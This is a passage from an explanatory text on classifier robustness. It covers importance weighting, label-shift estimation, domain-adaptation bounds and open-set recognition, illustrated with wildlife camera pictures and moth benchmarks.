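The loss grows quickly as the training set covers the new conditions less well. If only one training picture in 1,000 is from the night, night pictures get a weight of 800, and 10,000 test pictures are worth about 16. If none is from the night, the weight would be 0.8/0, which is undefined, so the calculation leaves out the night. Day pictures get a weight of 0.2, and the weighted error is 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%. The true error is 0.4% plus 0.8 times the error at night, so it could be anything from 0.4% to 80.4%, and the old pictures cannot narrow this range.

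Importance weighting therefore requires the support of the training distribution, the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability, to include everything that can occur in deployment. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, states the condition for inputs and labels together:

if P_te(x, y) > 0, then P_tr(x, y) > 0

Reweighting works only if the training data include some examples of every kind that appears in the new data. A novel class always violates this assumption, and a selection rule that people apply without exceptions can too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues discuss lenders, who learn whether applicants repay only if they approve the loan. If a lender accepts some risky applicants and rejects others, it can give the accepted ones more weight to represent the rest. It can't do this for a type of applicant it always rejects, because it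 has no repayment data for that type.

A tiny probability is enough to meet the mathematical condition. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, notes that some events may still be so rare in training that they look impossible in practice. The forest with one night picture in 1,000 meets the condition, but the ecologists would still have almost no information about night pictures.

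### Prior probability shift and the moving boundary

Changes in the class proportions call for a different correction. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, each input is a single number x. Inputs from class 0 follow a normal distribution centred at −1.5 and those from class 1 a normal distribution centred at 1.5, both with variance 0.5. The best classifier chooses whichever class has the larger P(y)P(x | y), so its boundary lies where the two are equal. Writing π₀ and π₁ for the class proportions, and leaving out a constant that both sides share, this means

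π₀ exp(−(x + 1.5)²) = π₁ exp(−(x − 1.5)²)

Taking logarithms and expanding the squares leaves 6x = −ln(π₁/π₀), so the boundary is at

x = −ln(π₁/π₀) / 6

If the classes are equally common in training, the boundary is at 0. If deployment has 20% of class 0 and 80% of class 1, the boundary moves to −ln(4)/6, or about −0.23. Inputs between −0.23 and 0, which were more likely to belong to class 0 in training, are now more likely to belong to class 1, even though the distribution of inputs within each class hasn't changed.

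Moving the boundary lowers the classifier's error rate in deployment only slightly, from 1.70% to 1.30%, because the two classes barely overlap and few inputs are ambiguous enough for the class proportions to matter. When classes resemble each other more closely, the proportions affect how more inputs are classified.

A classifier that outputs probabilities needs no retraining. Its outputs can be corrected with Bayes' theorem, by multiplying the probability of each class by P_te(y)/P_tr(y) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose deer and boar were equally common in training, but the animals in the new forest are 80% boar and 20% deer. A picture that the classifier rates as 60% deer and 40% boar gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for deer and 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 for boar. After rescaling, the probability of boar is 73%, so the label changes from deer to boar.

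### Estimating the new class proportions

The correction requires P_te(y), which the ecologists do not know if nobody has labelled the new pictures. Counting the classifier's answers is misleading because the count includes its mistakes. Lipton and colleagues show how to remove the effect of these mistakes.

Take a boar detector that flags 90% of boar pictures (its true-positive rate) and 20% of all others (its false-positive rate). The ecologists measured both rates on labelled pictures from the first forest. In the second forest it flags 34% of pictures. If q is the true share of boar there, the flags come from two groups:

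0.34 = 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.14/0.7 = 0.2, so 20% of the pictures show boar, not 34%. The calculation uses prior probability shift only to assume that the two rates are the same in both forests. That follows if boar pictures look the same in both, since the detector's answer depends only on the picture.

With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry for row i and column j is the probability, in training, that the classifier answers i and the truth is j. Let μ list how often the classifier gives each answer on the new pictures, and let w list the unknown ratios P_te(y)/P_tr(y). Then

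μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ

Lipton and colleagues call this black box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's answers and ignores how it reaches them. The classifier may be biased or inaccurate. They prove that the estimate converges to the truth as both samples grow, under three assumptions:

- P(x | y) is the same in training and deployment.
- Every class that occurs in deployment also occurs in training.
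- The confusion matrix has an inverse, which means that the classifier responds differently enough to each class.

The ecologists can use their labelled pictures to check the third assumption, but not the other two, which concern the new forest. If a species there were missing from the labelled pictures, the second assumption would fail, and the equations would wrongly divide its pictures among deer, fox and boar.

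A poor classifier makes the estimate noisy. In the boar example, any sampling error in the 34% gets divided by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the detector flagged 60% of boar and 50% of everything else, the error would be divided by 0.1, making it ten times as large. If it flagged both groups equally often, the flag rate would not depend on how many boar there were and could not be used to estimate their share. The estimate can also be negative. A flag rate of 15% would give q = −7%, since even a forest without boar should produce 20%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, but a result far below zero is also a warning that the false-positive rate has changed.

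Lipton and colleagues' motivating example is a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January it reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. They suspect that the real rate is higher still, because the classifier was trained when pneumonia was rare. If it catches half of all cases, for example, it must have a false-positive rate of about 0.05% to report 0.1% in August, and the January figure implies that 9.9% of patients are ill.

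Epidemiologists used this idea long before machine learning did, and Lipton and colleagues trace their estimator back to a 1966 paper on screening tests. They add the theory and apply the estimator to inputs as complex as images. On collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, the weights gave accurate estimates of the new proportions and improved the classifiers. A rival technique that compares the images directly could not handle more than about 8,000 examples. However, Lipton and colleagues created these shifts by resampling the classes, which kept P(x | y) unchanged by design. The experiments therefore show that the method works when its main assumption holds, but they don't measure how often it holds in practice.

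Another approach is an expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts from the training proportions, uses them to correct the classifier's probabilities on the new pictures, averages the corrected probabilities to get new proportions, and repeats until the proportions settle. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) points out that modern neural networks often give badly calibrated probabilities, which can make the algorithm less effective. The confusion-matrix method doesn't have this problem. As its title suggests, the paper favours correcting the calibration before using the probabilities.

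### Two corrections, two answers

Covariate shift and prior probability shift can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Suppose that half of the training pictures show boar and that the ecologists record only whether the detector flagged each new picture. In training, 82% of flagged pictures and 11% of unflagged ones showed boar. Under covariate shift these percentages still hold, so if the detector flags 34% of the new pictures, the share of boar is 0.34 × 82% + 0.66 × 11%, or about 35%. Under prior probability shift the share was 20%, which fits the 34% flag rate equally well.

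Tasche points out that without labels from deployment, many joint distributions match the observed inputs equally well, so data alone cannot show which of the two shifts has occurred. However, the inputs can sometimes rule out prior probability shift, because under that shift the new pictures must be a mixture of the old deer, fox and boar pictures in some proportions. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking this by weighting the old pictures by the estimated ratios and comparing them with the new ones. A mismatch is evidence against prior probability shift, but a match doesn't prove it, since covariate shift could have produced the same inputs.

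The usual approach is to decide on causal grounds. Tasche recommends models for covariate shift if the features cause the class, and models for prior probability shift if the class causes the features. For a forest with more boar, this favours the answer of 20%. The rule is less helpful when people have also changed how they collect the pictures. Switching cameras off by day selects pictures by their light, and if foxes are mostly active at night, it changes both the proportion of foxes and the share of fox pictures taken in the dark.

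Some researchers have tried to avoid the choice with a more general model, factorizable joint shift. It assumes only that the weight is a product, w(x, y) = u(x)v(y), and includes covariate shift and prior probability shift as special cases. Tasche shows that unlabelled data cannot determine u and v without further assumptions, so the ecologists would still have to supply the missing information.

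### A bound on the error in a new domain

The corrections above each assume that one factor of the distribution stays exactly the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what one can guarantee with less. They consider two-class problems and a family H of classifiers with VC dimension V. Given m unlabelled examples from each domain, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every classifier h in the family:

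ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D + 4 √( (2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the error in the target domain, which the ecologists want to know, and ε_S(h) is the error in the source domain, which they can measure.

D measures how much the inputs from the two domains differ in ways this family of classifiers can detect. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of the inputs in each domain. D is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs, as measured on the samples. Changes that make no difference to any pair's disagreements, such as a new timestamp in a corner that every classifier ignores, do not affect D. One can estimate a quantity of this kind by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. The divergence is near 0 if this classifier does no better than guessing, and 2, the maximum, if it never makes a mistake.

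The square-root term allows for the limited number of unlabelled examples, and it can be large. With a VC dimension of only 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 pictures from each forest, it is 0.57, or 57 percentage points. With a million pictures from each, it would be about 7 points.

The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in the two domains that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If no classifier in the family does well in both forests, λ is large and we cannot expect training on the first forest to produce a good classifier for the second. Estimating λ requires labels from the target domain, so the ecologists have to assume it is small.

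The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h*. If h is wrong on a target picture, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree at most ½D more often in the target domain than in the source domain, apart from sampling error. In the source domain they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. These bounds add up to the source error of h, plus ½D, plus the source and target errors of h*, which sum to λ.

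The bound can be far from the actual error. Suppose the cameras photograph only deer and boar, and use the day and night figures again. If the family contains two classifiers that disagree on every night picture and on no day picture, their disagreement rises from 20% to 80%, so ½D is 60 points. The bound is then at least 65.6%, while the true error is 16.4%. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, describes an alternative based on ratios. If labels depend on inputs in the same way in both domains and every input is at least C times as likely in the source as in the target, then

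ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) / C

Night pictures are a quarter as common in training as in deployment, so C is 0.25 and the bound is 5.6%/0.25 = 22.4%. This is much closer, but it assumes covariate shift. Ben-David adds that the bound is not very informative if the source error cannot be made small, and that learning these ratios may take unrealistically large samples.

### Making the domains look alike

Following the 2010 bound, many methods turn the pictures into internal features chosen so that the two forests look alike, which reduces D, while keeping the error in the first forest low. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) identifies two flaws in the argument for this strategy. The bound holds for a fixed set of features and does not account for information lost when training changes them. Requiring the features to match exactly is also often too strict.

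A change in class proportions shows why. Suppose 20% of the animals are boar in the first forest and 60% in the second. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them must answer "boar" equally often in both. One that is perfect in the first forest answers "boar" 20% of the time, so in the second it misses at least 40 of the 60 boar in every 100 pictures. The method has made D zero but λ large, and the ecologists cannot see λ. The 2019 paper proposes a bound that depends instead on how much of the target the source's support covers, and argues that penalising differences in density is often wasteful. That approach allows boar pictures to be more common in the second forest, provided similar pictures occurred in the first.

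A few labelled pictures from the target domain can reduce the dependence on λ more directly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse training that gives weight α to errors in the target domain and 1 − α to errors in the source. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½D + λ), so a larger α makes the difference between the forests matter less. But it also makes the result noisier, because training relies more on a small number of labelled pictures. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of texts, intermediate values of α did better than using only source data, only target data, or weighting all examples equally.

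### What no algorithm can guarantee

A small divergence D and a small λ are together enough for a guarantee. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove that covariate shift with only one of these conditions is not enough in general for any algorithm that has no labels from the target domain.

One of their examples uses inputs on a line between 0 and 1. Source inputs lie at the odd multiples of a small step and all have label 0. Target inputs lie at the even multiples and all have label 1. The two sets alternate so closely that any interval contains almost the same share of each, which makes the divergence tiny for classifiers that use a single threshold. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both domains with different labels. But a single-threshold classifier that fits the source perfectly gives all or nearly all target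 inputs the wrong label, 0.

Real pictures are similar to this example because the cameras will almost never take exactly the same picture twice. The assumption that identical pictures have the same label therefore does not directly constrain the labels of the new pictures. It is useful only if we also assume that similar pictures have similar labels.

The general proof constructs two possible worlds with the same labelled source pictures and the same unlabelled target pictures, but with the opposite label on every target picture in the second world. A learner receives the same data in both worlds, so its errors in the two add up to 100%. Therefore, for any algorithm and any sample size, in one of the worlds the error is at least 50% with probability at least one half.

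Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also show that importance weighting can greatly increase error. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The classifier must output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which is wrong only above 0.9. If all target inputs lie above 0.9, weighting makes the algorithm fit the source labels in that region, so the classifier outputs 1 there. For the same unlabelled target data, this reduces the error from 100% to 0% if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0.

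Weighting can fail even when the covariate-shift assumption holds. The failure case above breaks that assumption, but in the proof of the general theorem, the source and target inputs in that last tenth alternate as in the earlier example, so both cases are consistent with covariate shift. Requiring the source to cover the target doesn't help much either, because the outcome stays the same if the missing inputs are given a tiny probability.

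Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that adaptation can remain hard even under much stronger assumptions. They assume that covariate shift holds, that every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target, and that the learner knows a very simple family of classifiers containing a perfect one for the target. The number of examples the learner needs can still grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. The formula in Ben-David's slides shows that a learner would need about 870 trillion examples to reach an error of 10% with 90% confidence in the worst case.

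These results describe worst cases, in which labels are chosen to defeat the algorithm, and the labels of forest pictures are not chosen that way. Ben-David describes a more favourable assumption, that few inputs lie near the boundaries between classes. Under this assumption, giving each new picture the label of the most similar old one comes with a guarantee, if the old pictures cover the new ones well enough. The guarantee improves slowly when inputs have many dimensions. Halving one of its terms takes 2^(k+1) times as many labelled examples for inputs with k dimensions, which is 2,048 times as many for k = 10. The theorems do not rule out adaptation succeeding in practice, but its success depends on regularities in the pictures that the ecologists have not tested.

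### Concept shift needs new labels

In an X→Y problem, concept shift leaves P(x) unchanged, as in the earlier case where every cat and dog label flips. No method can detect this shift from unlabelled data, because anything computed from the inputs alone, including the classifier's predictions and confidence, has the same distribution as before.

This can happen with the cameras if the ecologists change their labelling rules. Suppose they used to label a picture showing both a deer and a fox as "deer" and now label it "fox". The classifier is then wrong on every such picture. Because the forest, the animals and the pictures are the same as before, the change can be seen only in the new labels.

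Concept shift in a Y→X problem usually changes the inputs. Boar with winter coats produce different pictures, and a test that compares old and new pictures may detect the difference, but it will not identify the cause. Lipton and colleagues propose a simple test of this kind, which compares how often the classifier gives each answer on the old and new data. Under prior probability shift and their other assumptions, these frequencies change if and only if the class proportions do. Outside those assumptions, a change still shows that something has shifted, but the frequencies can also stay the same despite a shift, since a classifier could mistake more boar for deer and more deer for boar in equal numbers.

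With labels from both domains, one can test for each kind of shift separately. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. It splits neatly in two ways:

KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y | x) = KL(y) + KL(x | y)

They train three classifiers to tell the two datasets apart, one using inputs and labels together, one using inputs alone and one using labels alone. From these they estimate KL(x, y), KL(x) and KL(y), and they get the other two terms by subtraction. To judge whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce, they repeat the calculation on artificial data in which the shift in question is absent. For the overall comparison, for instance, they shuffle the markers showing which dataset each example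 came from.

Detecting a large rise in error takes fewer labels than finding its cause. If the old error was 8% and the classifier now mislabels 20% of 200 independent, newly labelled pictures, the true error is between about 10% and 30% with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. The ecologists can tell that the error has risen, but not whether the boar have changed, the light has changed or someone has changed the labelling rules.

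### Preparing for unknown shifts and adapting during use

Everything so far assumes that the ecologists have pictures from the second forest before they adjust the classifier. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) sort methods for covariate shift by the target data they use: transfer learning uses labelled data, domain adaptation uses unlabelled data, and domain generalisation uses none.

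Domain generalisation usually relies on varied training data. The ecologists might train on ten forests and favour features that predict the animal in all of them, such as the shape of the head, over features that work in only some, such as snow on the ground. This assumes that features that predict the animal in all ten forests will also predict it in a new one. If snow happened to accompany foxes in all ten, the method would have no basis for favouring head shape over snow.

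Test-time adaptation updates a classifier while it is in use, based on the unlabelled pictures it receives. Many neural networks rescale their internal signals using averages from the training data, and one simple method recomputes those averages from recent pictures. If a new camera makes every picture darker, this can remove much of the difference. Other methods adjust the network to make its answers more confident. This helps if the classifier is mostly right, but if it has started to label boar as deer, it reinforces the mistake. Bursts of similar pictures also cause problems. If one boar stands in front of a camera for several minutes, nearly all the recent pictures show boar, so the new averages describe that boar and its surroundings rather than the forest as a whole.

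The impossibility results apply to both approaches, since neither uses labels from the target domain. Whether they help therefore has to be tested, and the answer can differ from forest to forest. Published comparisons are a weak guide. Tamang and colleagues report benchmark results for many methods, but they take the highest figure from each original paper without rerunning the methods, so a difference between two methods may come from the networks or the tuning. They also note that researchers have not agreed on the best way to detect shift in complex real-world data.

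The ecologists can compare an adapted classifier with the original by labelling some pictures from the second forest. With 500 independent pictures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 6 percentage points for each classifier's error. This margin is small enough to detect a large improvement or a serious failure, but not a gain of one or two points.

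## How can a classifier notice that an input belongs to none of its classes?

Corrections for data shift leave the classifier with the same three labels, so they cannot help it with a badger. It needs open-set recognition, which sorts the known animals and rejects all others. UIC's *Open-World Machine Learning and Classification* explains that traditional outlier detection looks for odd items within a given dataset and usually works without labels. An open-set recogniser instead trains only on the known classes, then has to judge each new picture as it arrives.

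### Why a badger can get a confident label

A neural classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit and written z_k, and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a classifier gives a badger picture scores of 4 for boar, 1 for deer and 0 for fox. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of boar is 54.6/58.3, or about 94%. The three probabilities have to add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these". At best, 94% is the probability that the picture shows a boar given that it shows a deer, a fox or a boar, and a badger picture shows none of those animals.

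Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Adding 5 to each score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. A clear picture of a boar with scores of 9, 6 and 5 therefore gets the same 94% as the badger, although its scores are much higher.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) gives an extreme example of misleading confidence. Other researchers had shown how to generate "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but get high scores from a network. One of these got a softmax probability of 1.0 for "baseball", while a real baseball got 0.94. Confidence isn't always this misleading. A photograph of rocks, which were not among the network's classes, was also classified as "baseball", but with a probability of only 0.15.

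### Open space risk and openness

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They describe each picture by a list of numbers, its features, which makes it a point in a space. A support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time, can separate boar from other animals with a flat boundary. It then labels everything on one side "boar", however far it is from any boar in the training set. Most of that side is open space, their term for the region far from known data, where no label has a good basis.

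Their open space risk is the share of the region labelled "boar" that lies in open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier answers "boar" and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball containing both O and the boar training pictures. Suppose there are two features, all training pictures lie within 1 of the centre, and the ball has a radius of 10. A straight boundary through the centre assigns half the ball to boar, and 99% of that half is open space, so the risk is 99%. If the classifier answered "boar" only on that side and within 1.1 of the centre, the risk would be (1.1² − 1)/1.1², or about 17%.

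A classifier could make this risk tiny by almost never answering "boar". Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two. Their own method adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so that "boar" occupies a slab instead of half the space.

R_O depends on the size of the ball and on where open space is taken to begin, and Scheirer and colleagues offer the formula as only one possibility. Jafarzadeh and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that many modern networks rescale their features to a fixed length, so no picture can be very far from the others and almost any method can be said to have a bounded open space risk. They add that overlap may matter at least as much as distance. If badgers have nearly the same features as boar,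 they don't fall in open space, so limiting the risk there won't stop the classifier from labelling them as boar.

The openness measure also comes from Scheirer and colleagues. Their original formula uses three counts:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes) )

Target classes are those the system has to identify. With deer, fox and boar as both training and target classes, and badgers and wallabies added in testing, openness is 1 − √(6/8), or 13.4%. Openness is supposed to lie between 0 and 100%, but the formula can fall below 0 when there are fewer target classes than training classes. If the ecologists want to identify only boar and testing adds only badgers, it gives 1 − √(6/5), or about −10%. The later version from Geng and colleagues avoids this by using the number of training classes in place of the number of target classes.

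### Scores for unfamiliar pictures

Most methods compute a score s(x) for each picture x that should be higher for unfamiliar pictures, and reject the picture if its score exceeds a threshold. Many of these scores work with an already trained classifier and need no further training.

The simplest is based on the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k

For the badger with scores of 4, 1 and 0, s(x) is only 0.06, so the classifier would accept it as a boar. A badger with scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 has a highest probability of 40% and an s(x) of 0.60, which a moderate threshold would reject. The method relies on novel animals producing uncertain predictions. Bendale and Boult found that it helps but is fairly weak.

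Two other scores keep the overall level that softmax discards. One is the negative of the largest logit. The other is the energy:

E(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

The badger has an energy of −4.07 and the clear boar −9.07, so a threshold of −6 would reject the badger and accept the boar, even though their softmax probabilities are the same. With K classes, −E(x) exceeds the largest logit by at most ln K, which is 1.1 for three classes, so the two scores often rank pictures similarly. Both can wrongly reject a known animal if its logits are low for another reason, such as poor light.

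Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal features instead of its class scores. Let φ(x) be the features of a picture, μ_c the average features of class c in training, and Σ a covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, use the usual squared form, with one matrix shared by all classes:

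s(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The inverse matrix makes a given difference count for more in directions where known animals vary little. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A picture that differs from the average boar by 3 in the first feature alone has a squared distance of 3²/2² = 2.25. One that differs by 1.5 in the second alone has a squared distance of 1.5²/0.5² = 9, so it is more unusual. The score works best if each class forms a single cloud of roughly the same shape. Zhu and colleagues point out that measuring the distance to the nearest training pictures avoids that assumption.

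OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's method, gives the classifier an explicit "unknown" output. It works in several steps:

1. For each class, average the vectors of logits from the training pictures that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those pictures lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances.
3. For a new picture, use the fitted distributions to estimate the probability that it is an outlier for each of its highest-scoring classes.
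4. Move a corresponding part of each of those classes' scores to "unknown", then apply softmax to all the scores.

If the badger has a 90% probability of being an outlier among boar, a simplified version that adjusts only the top class lowers its boar score from 4 to 0.4 and gives the other 3.6 to "unknown". Softmax over the four scores then gives "unknown" about 88%. In Bendale and Boult's example, the same procedure reduced the fooling image's probability of "baseball" from 1.0 to 0.00. They acknowledge that it can miss an unknown class closely related to a known one because the pattern of scores may be too similar, which is the difficulty with badgers and boar.

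### Choosing a threshold and measuring detection

The ecologists can choose a threshold without any pictures of novel animals. They compute s(x) for labelled pictures of known animals that they kept out of training, and pick the value that 5% of the scores exceed. If they then check this false-alarm rate on fresh pictures of known animals, Hoeffding's inequality gives its margin of error, provided that later pictures of known animals are IID draws from the same distribution.

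There is no similar guarantee for recall, the share of novel animals that the detector catches. The ecologists can estimate it with badgers, but the result may not apply to wallabies. Costache and colleagues also note that the best threshold depends on the share of unknown inputs, and people usually can't estimate that share in advance.

Researchers often compare scores without choosing a threshold, usually by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a random novel picture has a higher s(x) than a random known one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three known pictures have scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two novel ones have scores of 3 and 5. The novel picture has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

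The false-positive rate at 95% recall, often written FPR95, is the share of known pictures that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of novel ones. In the small example, catching both novel pictures means also flagging the known picture with a score of 4, so the rate is one in three.

Some papers treat known pictures as the positives instead. FPR95 is then the share of novel pictures the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. For the same five scores, FPR95 would be one in two. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

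Neither measure includes mistakes between known classes. A detector can have an excellent AUROC while the classifier behind it confuses deer with boar, so researchers usually also report accuracy on the known classes.

### False alarms when novel animals are rare

AUROC and FPR95 also don't depend on how common novel animals are, but the share of flagged pictures that are actually novel does. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pictures show novel animals, and the detector flags 80% of these and 5% of the known ones. It then flags 80 of the 100 novel pictures and 495 of the 9,900 known ones, so only 14% of the 575 flagged pictures are novel.

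In general, if π is the share of novel pictures, r the recall and a the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

If 10% of the pictures were novel, 64% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. With 1% novel pictures, the ecologists would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8% for half the alarms to be correct.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged pictures. If the ecologists check each one, the detector is quite useful, since they find 80% of the novel animals by looking at less than 6% of the pictures. But if the system starts a new class from everything it flags, that class will consist mostly of deer, foxes and boar.

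Tests on moths show the same effect. For *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) collected 197 photographs on Barro Colorado Island in Panama of 133 species missing from their training data. They judged 59 of these species likely to be new to science because their DNA differed by more than 1.5% from the closest match in a reference database.

In *CUBE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a new detector on these photographs and got an AUROC of 96.1%. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision over different levels of recall, was only 38.8%. They don't give the share of novel photographs, but it was about 1% if they used all 18,163 known test photographs in the benchmark. Their FPR95 was 16.1%. If that figure treats novel species as the positives, catching 95% of the novel photographs would also have flagged about 2,900 known ones, and only 6% of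 the alarms would have been right.

The choice of measure can also change which detector looks better. On the Panama photographs, a variant of Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 90.9% and an AUPR of 5.9%. Another method, ASCOOD, had a lower AUROC (81.1%) but nearly twice the AUPR (11.1%). If taxonomists have time to check only the highest-scoring pictures, AUPR is probably the better guide.

### Accuracy on known classes and detection of new ones

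In 2022 Sagar Vaze and colleagues reported that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to detect unknown ones better. They argued that a well-trained ordinary classifier with a simple score could compete with specialised methods. This changed what counts as a fair comparison, since a new rejection method may look good only because its underlying classifier is better.

Later results are mostly consistent with this. Chen and colleagues adapted two versions of the same network to Central American moths, one pretrained on general photographs and the other on pictures of living things. The version pretrained on living things was more accurate on known species (91.1% against 83.6%), and its softmax score was also better at detecting new species from the region (AUROC of 90.2% against 85.0%).

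A more accurate classifier isn't always better at detecting new classes, however. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees examples from other classes. On Central American moths, this method was slightly less accurate than the ordinary classifier (84.0% against 85.4%) but had a higher AUROC on new local species (89.5% against 86.7% for softmax).

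The choice of features can matter more than the choice of score. Bhatti and colleagues trained classifiers on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and used the other four as unknowns. With features from ResNet-50, a standard image network, AUROC was 60% for softmax, 65% for energy and 48% for Mahalanobis distance. With features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, all three reached 84% to 88%. The 48% is slightly worse than chance, so novel pictures were on average no further from the known classes than known pictures were. This is consistent with Jafarzadeh and colleagues' concern about overlap.

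### Tests on wildlife and insects

Earlier studies often used different pairs of known and unknown data, which made their results hard to compare. Chen and colleagues describe OpenOOD, first released in 2022, as the first benchmark to standardise the tests. Four of its original tests treated a whole dataset as known and other datasets as unknown. Another four divided the classes of one small dataset into known and unknown. Recent methods have done substantially better than softmax on tests with very different images, such as telling the general photographs in ImageNet from the plants and animals in iNaturalist.

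Open-Insect is a harder test, because many of its moth species look alike. For each of three regions, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on the region's known moths, then tested 38 methods on three kinds of unknown: other moths from the same or neighbouring areas, moths from Australia, and animals that are not moths, mostly other insects. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for five scores in two of the regions, each averaged over three training runs.

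| Score | Northeastern North America: local moths | Australian moths | Non-moths | Central America: local moths | Australian moths | Non-moths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.7 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
| Largest logit | 73.8 | 79.4 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 91.6 |
| Energy | 72.8 | 78.2 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 86.7 | 91.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 73.6 | 79.2 | 94.4 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 92.1 |
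| OpenMax | 70.0 | 75.9 | 63.8 | 81.9 | 82.7 | 86.6 |

Softmax did best on both kinds of moth in both regions, despite the theoretical case against it. In North America it beat energy by about 14 points on local moths, so keeping the overall level of the scores didn't help there. Chen and colleagues conclude that softmax and methods derived from it remain a strong baseline for classes that look alike.

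Masking parts of the photographs tested whether the detector was responding to the moths or to their surroundings. In a set of Central American photographs, masking the insect lowered the AUROC of softmax from 80% to 47%, about the same as guessing, while masking the background lowered it only to 76%. This suggests that the detector relied mainly on the moths, but it is weak evidence about wildlife cameras, where the animal may fill only a small part of the picture.

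Training a classifier with extra species helps if they resemble the unknown species it will be given. Chen and colleagues tested an energy-based method on new moths from Central America. Its AUROC was 90.1% when the training examples of "other" were moths from elsewhere, and 85.3% when they were unrelated everyday images.

CUBE, a method from Tan and colleagues, uses the extra species more selectively, matching each one to the known species it most resembles. It learns a separate boundary around every known species. This suits badgers, because the classifier needs to distinguish them from boar rather than from known animals in general. CUBE had an AUROC of 95.8% on local moths in Central America, and 96.0% when it also used the location of each photograph.

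Much of the improvement over the 2025 results came from a stronger classifier. Tan and colleagues used a newer network and larger images, which raised accuracy on known species to 93.7%. Their system already had an AUROC of 92.9% when trained only on known species. Simple training with extra species raised this to 94.9%, and adding the remaining parts of CUBE raised it to 95.8%.

Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, tested several methods on pictures much closer to the ecologists' own. Their Swedish classifier sorts animals, many photographed by camera traps, into 18 groups that include deer, foxes, and wild boar with other pigs. Softmax had an AUROC of 91.2%. At a threshold that rejected 89% of unknown animals, accuracy fell from 98% to 82% for deer, from 96% to 82% for foxes and from 92% to 62% for boar. A false-alarm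 rate averaged over all known animals would hide these differences, and the ecologists' counts would make boar look rarer than they are.

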